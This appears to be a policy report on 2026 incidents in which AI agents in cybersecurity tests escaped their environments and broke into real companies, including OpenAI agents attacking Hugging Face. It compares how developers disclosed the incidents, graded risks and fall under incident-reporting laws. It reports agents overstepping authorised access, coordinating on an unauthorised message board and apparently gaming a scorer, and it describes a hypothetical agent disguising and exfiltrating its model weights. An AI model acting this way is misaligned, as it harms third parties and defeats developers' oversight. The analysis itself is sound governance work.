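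An agreement to share information probably would not have led OpenAI to notify other developers, because its own incident leaders were not aware of the problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. The company is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, how severe each is, and who may stop a test. The rules will cover notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but OpenAI's outline of them does not mention notices to other developers.

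METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, gives an outside view of the agents but very little of OpenAI itself. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, starting on July 29. They counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised message board, and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The activity went on for five days in July, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face only a week later.

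METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so nobody independent has checked the dates on which OpenAI says it learned things. The closest corroboration is a remark in a footnote that several researchers had told METR of models setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR also did not test OpenAI's claim that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

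OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text, but METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its judgment in drafting was influenced by not wanting to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to trust, but outside investigators who depend on a company's invitation will always have some reason to soften their criticism.

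### One tester and four developers

Models from all four developers entered outside systems during tests run by Irregular, the security-testing company. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports Google's confirmation, the last of the four. The Hugging Face incident differs because OpenAI ran that test in its own environment. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* wrongly traced every incident known in August to Irregular.

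Irregular's exercise asked a model to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden data. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers had picked a company name that turned out to belong to a real website, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Models from several of Irregular's customers then attacked the real site, so the same organisation was probably the victim in several developers' incidents.

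Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April and Google's from May. Nobody noticed the April incidents at the time, so there was no warning that could have led Irregular to close the connection before Google's test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the discovery of the faulty connection to late July, for both Irregular and Anthropic. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Irregular found that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, in logs full of attacks the models were supposed to make. Better sharing between developers would not have helped before July 24, because nobody had detected the incidents.

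After that, the warning spread quickly. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told Google in late July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a post on August 4 that Irregular had told it on July 29. The date Meta found out is not public. Irregular had fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement on July 30, so by then the warnings could no longer prevent break-ins through the same exercise. But they let each developer look for victims, some of whom did not know their passwords had been taken months before.

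Irregular warned its customers privately despite confidentiality, but was much less forthcoming in public. It timed its own post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their procedures. The Record noted that the post did not give the number of incidents, and named three developers involved: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If Irregular published before September 18, it had either left Google out of "all relevant customers" or not regarded Google's incidents as relevant, and either would have misled readers. Irregular also attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three scenarios. The two accounts are consistent only if Irregular meant just the case of the duplicated name.

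In the British case, the government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access for a test but had not spelled out how they were allowed to use it. It found 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved models from a developer that OpenAI did not name. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's agent had left publicly visible. Because one developer's agent can use what another's leaves behind, each developer has a direct interest in hearing about the other's incidents. The institute noticed the activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour, but OpenAI did not hear about it until August 3.

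### Public news set off the reviews

Anthropic says it began searching its past tests for models that had reached the internet on July 23, in response to OpenAI's first public account, published on July 21. It stopped all cyber tests the same day, went through 141,006 runs and had identified the three incidents by July 24. Anthropic then notified Irregular, a supplier it shared with OpenAI. That notice led to the discovery of another incident, involving OpenAI's own models, and Irregular notified OpenAI. The sequence took eight days from OpenAI's first account.

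OpenAI and Anthropic were both part of the FMF's agreement, so OpenAI could have warned Anthropic privately. Neither Anthropic's post nor Irregular's mentions such a warning. OpenAI may have sent one confidentially, but Anthropic apparently wasn't already working on the problem, since it started its review two days after the public post. If OpenAI had waited until it knew about Hugging Face, a private warning would have given Anthropic only one extra day. A warning would have been far more useful in May or June, when agents had already reached the internet and no one outside OpenAI knew.

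The record does not show whether the other two developers, Google and Meta, had begun internal reviews before Irregular contacted them. Google knew by the end of July. Meta has not said when it ran its test, discovered the incident or notified the victim. Mann first reported the Meta incident in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident in a statement that Huo (2026) called brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

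### Would earlier disclosure have been inaccurate or unsafe?

Early accounts of these incidents contained mistakes. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had gone to Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, but METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI also described one of the models as "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release. Hugging Face revised its account too. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it expanded its first notice on July 27 and later corrected the length of the attack. On July 30 it corrected what it had said about third parties, a kind of mistake that can damage the reputation of someone uninvolved, and made clear that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's set-up.

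Omissions were at least as common as errors. On July 28, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or large as the Hugging Face break-in. It later revealed that in May its agents had also hacked RubyGems, a community-run service for sharing software, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

The first notice was still useful despite these faults. To start its review, Anthropic needed to know only that agents in a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet and broken into a real company, and OpenAI reported that correctly on July 21. The companies then publicly corrected the details within days or weeks. The Decoder reports that METR has made a similar argument about outside investigations, saying that a full one may take weeks or months but a narrower one could establish basic facts much sooner.

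Publishing too much is a more serious danger, because a transcript of a successful attack may contain the victim's passwords as well as the method. Irregular therefore wants companies to agree in advance on how they will share such material. The danger is a good reason to restrict details but a weak reason to delay the notice itself. Both companies published within a week of discovery. OpenAI did not name the vulnerable software in its first post, but identified it a week later, after reporting the flaw to the maker. Anthropic named none of its victims, one of which it had still not reached, and published only one of the transcripts.

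Google, which waited longest, argued instead that this was not a case of misalignment, because the intrusions had done no harm and its model had stopped each time it realised the target was real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for flaws and report them to the owner. The comparison is poor, because a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to test its systems, and these three had invited nobody. Google confirmed the incidents only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Sabin (2026) observed in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the only AI laboratories that had not disclosed a lapse.

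Google's silence probably did little harm to other developers, since by early August Irregular had warned at least some of its customers and OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly described the same fault. It did more harm to researchers. Anthropic had reported that one of its models kept attacking after recognising that the target was real, that another reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and that the newest stopped. The three runs in which Google's model stopped would have been a useful comparison and would have reflected well on Google. The company may have expected the unwelcome attention to outweigh that benefit. In late August Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena over Hugging Face, and other states had asked it to preserve its documents.

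## How differently do developers name and grade the same risks?

Google said that its model's break-ins were not a case of misalignment. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim, because Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "misalignment" as the name for a group of risks without defining it, and other developers use the word to mean different things. Terms that sound more exact, such as "critical" and "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), also vary in meaning between companies.

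The current texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8; version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated April 17; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI was preparing a new version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 text in late October. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a second scale, with numbered tiers, to meet Californian and European law. The wording for Meta and xAI comes from METR's December 2025 comparison, and both companies may have changed it since.

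### What the frameworks have in common

METR looked for nine elements in the frameworks of twelve developers. All twelve frameworks cover deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and policy updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Eight include conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to testing that brings out a model's full capabilities. Six frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, contain all nine elements, while xAI's contains six.

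The frameworks also overlap in the threats they cover. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common, while persuasion, autonomous replication and deception of developers appear in only some. Meta and xAI cover fewer of the main threats than the other three companies, and set their thresholds differently from each other.

| | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | "Chemical & Biological risks" | Part of "Malicious Use" |
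| Cyberattack | "Cybersecurity" | Part of "Malicious Use" |
| Automated AI research | No category | No category |
| Loss of control | No category | "Loss of Control" |
| Threshold | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Quantitative thresholds, with heavy emphasis on benchmarks |
| Baseline | What attackers could do without the model, as "uniquely" implies | A fixed score needs none |
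| What crossing it triggers | Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | xAI has conditions for halting deployment, but none for halting development |

These common elements are structural. In METR's table, two companies count as alike if both have a threshold for biological weapons, even if the thresholds are far apart. The table also dates quickly. METR credited Anthropic with conditions for halting development based on version 2.2 of its policy, which Anthropic rewrote two months later. Anthropic's firm promises to delay a highly capable model now apply only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Competitors' risk ratings would supply some of that information if Anthropic could compare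 them with its own.

### Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks

Misuse thresholds usually depend on a baseline of what an attacker could do without the model. The further back a developer sets that baseline, the more of the attacker's success it attributes to the model.

| Developer | Name of the risk and level | Threshold | Baseline | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production (CB-1) | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophe | None stated | Anthropic maintains or improves its "ASL-3" protections, including classifiers, jailbreak testing and security controls |
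| Anthropic | Novel chemical/biological weapons production (CB-2) | A well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, from designing an agent to spreading it | The best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic applies protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advises policymakers on early detection |
| OpenAI | Biological and Chemical, High | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | OpenAI needs safeguards before release and security controls during development |
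| OpenAI | Biological and Chemical, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a regulated or new biological threat without human help | None stated | OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it plans no release |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI | Google recommends security level 2+ and requires a safety case (an argument that the risk is acceptable) before external release |
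| OpenAI | Cyber offense, Tier 2 | The model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | None stated | OpenAI does not release the model unless safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | With tools but no human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal | None stated | OpenAI needs safeguards during development, and must halt further work until it has specified them |
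| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | As for CBRN |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | | | |

A new model might explain a laboratory technique as well as the chatbots of 2024 did, but no better. It would add a good deal compared with the tools of 2021 or a world without generative AI, but nothing compared with the products already on sale. Google measures the capability from the older baseline but takes the newer one into account when it decides on release. If another company's public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards, Google considers its own release less likely to add much risk. One company's poor safeguards can therefore make it easier for another to release a dangerous model, and Google needs to know about its competitors' models to apply its own rule.

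The companies also differ in how much harm their terms describe. OpenAI's governance framework covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19, which killed millions. Throughout its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in what it calls the plain meaning of the word, gives existential threats as an example, and expressly declines to adopt a legal definition. Google gives no figure for "severe" harm, or for the lower "tracked" level it added to its CBRN category in April 2026 for harm that is significant but not severe.

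Microsoft and OpenAI both use the ratings High and Critical but define them differently. Under the Microsoft wording that METR quotes, a model is Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known CBRN weapon. OpenAI would rate the same model High unless it had further capabilities. Both companies belong to the FMF, so one could send the other a warning marked "High" or "Critical" through the FMF's channel.

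### CB-1 and CB-2 against High and Critical

CB-1 and OpenAI's High both describe a person with basic technical training and a kind of weapon that already exists. A model that reaches CB-1 would almost certainly reach High as well.

A model that OpenAI rates High would not necessarily reach Anthropic's CB-1. Suppose a model can guide a biology graduate through making a known toxin but can't help with spreading it. OpenAI asks only whether the novice could create the threat, so it would rate the model High. Anthropic also asks whether the novice could deploy the weapon and whether the result could be catastrophic, so the model would probably fall short of CB-1. OpenAI's 2021 baseline also makes High easier to reach, since almost any capable model adds something to the tools of that year.

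Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical thresholds both concern new weapons, and Anthropic again requires more. To reach CB-2, a model must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the team using it must be able to take a weapon from design to dissemination. OpenAI requires only that an expert could use the model to develop a new agent comparable to those in the CDC's most dangerous class. A model that helped with the agent but not with its delivery could therefore be Critical without reaching CB-2.

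OpenAI's other route to Critical has no equivalent in CB-2. If a model connected to laboratory equipment produced a long-known, regulated pathogen without human help, OpenAI would rate it Critical. Under Anthropic's policy it would count towards CB-1 at most, because the pathogen is not new. OpenAI also requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. For CB-2, Anthropic commits to protections of about the present strength over a wider range of uses. It thinks such models call for much stricter security, but presents this only as a recommendation to the industry.

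A company can therefore take Anthropic's "CB-2" to mean something close to OpenAI's "Critical", but not the reverse. It also needs to know the date of the rating. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). By early 2026 the threshold concerned expert-backed teams, and in May it became the present test of replacing a specialist. Anthropic described the May change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, though a model could pass one test and fail the other. Anthropic's thresholds also no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI still labels its tiers CBRN, but the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats.

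### What other developers would call GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, designated GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The other frameworks would rate the same model as follows.

| Framework | Rating for Astra | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework | Tier 3 | Almost nothing, since the wording is nearly the same |
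| Google DeepMind | Probably cyber uplift level 1 | The difference between OpenAI's High and Critical |
| Meta | Possibly critical | Meta would first have to judge whether Astra alone makes a catastrophic scenario possible |
| xAI | No translation possible | xAI would have to run its own benchmarks on Astra |
| Anthropic | No translation possible | Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack |

Google has only one cyber threshold, and a model well below Astra could cross it. If Google told OpenAI that a new Gemini model had reached cyber uplift level 1, OpenAI would not know whether to prepare for a model like Astra or one a full level lower. Google's framework gives no reason for stopping at one level. It recommends no more than security level 2+ at that level because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage if someone stole the model, so the benefits of stricter security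 would probably not justify the harm to innovation.

Anthropic's entry is blank because Astra's hacking ability would not by itself trigger anything under the company's policy. That does not mean Anthropic would consider Astra harmless. It describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety, and METR listed cyber operations among the threats in the policy as recently as December 2025.

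OpenAI has given its "Critical" rating to two very different models. GPT-6.1 Terra, which received it in October, is a cheap model for office work that OpenAI released to all Plus subscribers. GPT-6 Cyber, which received it in November, is a model for finding and exploiting security flaws that only vetted customers can use, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The rating describes what a model could do without its safeguards, so it doesn't measure the risk from the model as released, with safeguards in place. OpenAI did not settle those safeguards in advance. A 2025 forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

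Developers could compare test results more easily than risk labels. OpenAI reported that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Another developer could give its own model the same tasks and compare the counts, provided OpenAI also disclosed how much computing and expert time it had used.

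### Automated research and loss of control

The frameworks diverge further on risks that come from the model itself. OpenAI tracks "AI self-improvement" in its Preparedness Framework, with High and Critical levels, but treats it as part of loss of control in its governance framework. Anthropic separates the two risks, and Google puts them in one category with separate thresholds.

| Developer | Name of the risk and level | Threshold | Baseline | What crossing it triggers |
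|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | The expected pace and the fastest sustained pace so far, both without much AI help | Anthropic logs all critical development work, tests alignment systematically and submits its risk report to outside review |
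| Google DeepMind | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates | Google recommends security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | ML R&D automation level 1 | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Google's own researchers | Google recommends security level 4, for the whole field |
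| OpenAI | Loss of control, Tier 2 | The model roughly equals a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Human experts | OpenAI does not release the model unless safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable |
| OpenAI | Loss of control, Tier 3 | The model surpasses the best experts, and monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading control | Human experts | As for Tier 2 |
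| Anthropic | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the system, and it has enough access and skill that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | None stated | Anthropic reports on the system's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and Situational Awareness | Google cannot rule out that the model, without further safeguards, would significantly undermine human control | None stated | Google reassesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable |

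Automated research is the closest match, because Anthropic and Google both ask whether a model can replace researchers and whether progress has sped up. Their thresholds still differ. A model that could do all the research at three times the cost of the staff would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's. If AI progress rose to 1.5 times its previous rate, Google might well call that substantial, while Anthropic's threshold requires the rate to double.

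Anthropic's definition of doubling the rate of progress sets a demanding test. If, for example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

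OpenAI's and Google's ratings for loss of control can't be translated directly into Anthropic's, because Anthropic's threshold depends on how a company uses the model, while OpenAI and Google grade what the model can do wherever it runs. A model that writes most of the code for its successor could cross Anthropic's threshold, but the same model answering customers' questions would not. To apply its threshold to a model that OpenAI rated Tier 2, Anthropic would also need to know how the model is used.

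### Words for what a model does

Terms for a model's behaviour differ in whether they require intention. METR defines deceptive alignment as a model intentionally deceiving its developers by "appearing aligned with their objectives when monitored" while secretly pursuing conflicting ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also includes intention in its definition of sandbagging, "intentionally underperforming". Google's "stealth" doesn't require intention, because it is the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms", which a model can have without ever using.

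Two companies could both say they had tested the same model for deception, though one measured how often it misled its testers and the other measured whether it was able to. The first could report a rate near zero and the second a dangerous ability, and both could be right. A third company could look only at outcomes. For example, OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, whatever the model was trying to achieve.

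Google's denial of misalignment is consistent with some of these definitions. Its model stopped each time it recognised a real target and, as far as the public accounts show, deceived nobody. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, however, depends on whether a system could plausibly carry out sabotage if someone directed it towards that goal, on purpose or by accident, so a model's restraint in a few tests would not show that it falls below the threshold. The threshold also concerns far more serious sabotage than those break-ins. The two companies would therefore need much more than a shared term to discuss the same event.

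The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are even harder to classify. They were apparently trying to understand the automatic scorer, which resembles reward hacking, the usual term for getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend. But they also coordinated on an unauthorised message board, which some researchers would call scheming. Neither term appears in Anthropic's or Google's framework, so the companies have no agreed threshold that a warning about either could cite.

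### Catalogues and shared scales

Several projects offer common terms. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, gathers risks from many published classifications and sorts them by cause and subject. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists the techniques that attackers use against AI systems and gives each an identifier, which a developer could include in a warning to specify the kind of attack. Neither catalogue sets the level at which a model becomes dangerous, so they can't be used to translate CB-1 into High. The FMF's briefs are more relevant to that problem because they cover how developers choose thresholds, as well as how much detail about biological tests they should report and to whom.

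Developers make some use of this work. Google DeepMind cites the FMF's technical reports and METR's comparison as part of the discussion that informed its framework. OpenAI says it takes feedback from the FMF where appropriate and draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and on NIST's guidance on AI risk. Neither Anthropic nor Google cites the MIT repository or ATLAS in its framework, though their security teams may still use ATLAS. Google refers to its "internal risk taxonomies". The FMF's briefs may have had some influence, but developers' thresholds still differ.

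Developers have had more success with a shared scale for security. RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of model weights by the strength of the attackers it should withstand, and both Anthropic and Google refer to its levels. Both recommend about level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research. For new biological weapons, Anthropic also recommends roughly level 4, while Google recommends 2+ for its CBRN threshold, reasoning that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. Part of this gap comes from the companies having different attackers in mind, but readers can see the gap immediately because both companies use the same scale. However, Google adopts RAND's goals but not its specific measures, and Anthropic claims only to be "roughly in line" with RAND's levels, so two companies at level 4 could have quite different controls.

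OpenAI has recently proposed a common measure of capability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with perplexity as the main measure alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI published initial figures for its own models, but they come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also a poor guide to any particular danger, because a model could predict text better than its predecessor without being any better at making weapons.

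OpenAI has a reasonable motive for wanting a common standard. It paused training of its most capable models in 2026 without knowing whether its competitors applied comparable rules, and it argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. The standard would also bind those competitors to a measure OpenAI had chosen.

### Should everyone use the same terms?

Anthropic's record is the best argument against early standardisation. The company has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. At first it treated a model's ability to replicate autonomously as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it reduced that threshold to a checkpoint because it had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not call for them. It later dropped fixed lists of controls for future models, calling them "overly rigid". If the whole industry had adopted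 the 2023 text, other companies might have spent years testing for the wrong thing, and changing the standard would have needed everyone's consent.

Separate frameworks also let companies disagree about which risks belong in them. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and chose to handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, and still calls it exploratory. OpenAI has since listed manipulation in its governance framework, without assigning it tiers, and still thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. Imposing a common vocabulary in 2025 would have meant deciding whether manipulation belonged in these frameworks before anyone had good evidence.

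Such experiments are useful only if someone can compare the results. When one company reports CB-1 and another reports High, an outsider cannot tell whether the second company's models are more dangerous or its threshold is lower. Nor can anyone learn which threshold gave the better warning. The argument for variety therefore counts against a single set of terms but still supports some means of comparison.

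Developers could make that comparison by mapping their scales to each other. Each would keep its own labels and state, for every threshold, who gets help, with what, through which steps, compared with which baseline, and under which version of the policy. OpenAI already does something similar between two scales of its own. Tiers 2 and 3 for CBRN in its governance framework repeat its High and Critical thresholds for biology almost word for word, so it can answer to regulators on one scale and run its own programme on the other.

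The map would also have to record how sure the developer was. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule that out, even with no direct evidence. Google uses "alert thresholds" that come slightly before the real ones. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. At present the same label can mean either "our tests showed this" or "we could not exclude this", and a competitor would respond differently to each.

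Someone would have to update the map with every new version, and it still could not give Astra a rating under Anthropic's policy or turn a written threshold into a score on xAI's benchmarks. In those cases the sender would have to share the test results, which are more commercially sensitive than a label.

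## What counts as an incident, and who must be told?

Developers can grade their models in their own terms, but a law that requires incident reports needs one definition of an incident for every company. California's definition has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU has its own definition and a voluntary code of practice that adds deadlines and details. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has published a broader definition. It has no legal force, but the European Commission (2025) aims to align the EU's incident monitoring with the OECD's work wherever possible.

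### Four definitions

In May 2024, the OECD defined an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The OECD defined an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so the term covers near misses. Neither definition sets a minimum amount of harm.

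California's law is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is an event that fits any of four clauses:

- Weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
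- Catastrophe: a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer's loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same two figures, evidently taken from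 the law. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

New York replaced the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it took effect. The new text, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repeats California's four clauses almost word for word. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White single out the reporting deadline as a marked departure, since New York allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days.

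*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. These four results are close to the OECD's four kinds of harm, but the EU mostly requires the harm to be serious.

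Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) uses the same phrase, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators assume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act. Google and OpenAI signed the code and Meta refused, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still report serious incidents, but it can show compliance another way.

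| | OECD | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | AI incident, AI hazard | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| In force | No legal force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duty from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Harm threshold | Any harm of the listed kinds, or none for a hazard | Death or injury; catastrophe; none for deception | Same as California | Mostly serious harm; any infringement of the relevant rights laws |
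| Near misses | Covered as hazards | Only under the deception clause | Same as California | Only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident |
| Internal use | Covered, because "development" counts | Covered | Covered if the company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | Models used only for research or prototyping before release fall outside |
| Deadline | None | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
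| Recipient | None | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Does not apply | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Article 78 of the Act binds authorities to confidentiality |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |

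Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the Californian start date, and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives both European ones. The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as some hiring tools, but it has little bearing on what frontier developers find in their own models.

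In both states, smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine if they don't, because the fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue in California and about 3% in the EU. The EU fine could therefore influence a large developer's decision about whether to report, while California's probably matters less than the embarrassment of having broken the law.

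### The break-in at Hugging Face and a near miss

Whether the July 2026 break-in counts as an incident depends on how the definition is worded. OpenAI's agents left a test environment and entered a real company's systems, but no one is known to have been physically injured.

In a hypothetical near miss, an agent running on an unreleased model is taking a routine internal coding test when it opens the file that holds the model's weights. It renames the file to look like an ordinary log and tries to send it to an outside server. A firewall blocks the transfer, and nobody outside the company is affected.

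| Clause | Hugging Face break-in | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York: weights | No. There are no reports of injury | No injury |
| California and New York: catastrophe | No. The known damage is far below the threshold | No harm |
| California and New York: loss of control | No. The agents escaped control, but without known injury | No injury |
| California and New York: deception | Unknown. It depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much catastrophic risk this showed | Probably, if the developer finds a materially greater catastrophic risk |
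| New York: scope | The law was not in force. In 2027 the answer would depend on where OpenAI developed or ran the models | Depends on where the company developed or ran the model |
| EU: is the model covered? | Probably not the prototype. The other model would be, if it was on the EU market and advanced enough | Probably not, because the model is unreleased |
| EU: did a listed harm occur? | Unknown. It depends on the data taken and the damage done | No |
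| EU code: cybersecurity breach | Fits the wording, but the event must also be a serious incident under the Act | Fits the wording, with the same condition |
| OECD | An incident if the intrusion harmed property or rights, otherwise a hazard | Hazard |

In California, then, a company may have a clearer duty to report the near miss than to report a break-in at another company. The break-in involved two of the three kinds of conduct that the law associates with catastrophe, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, but it did too little damage to fall under the catastrophe clause. It also falls outside the loss-of-control clause, which requires an injury no matter how many companies an agent enters or how many passwords it steals.

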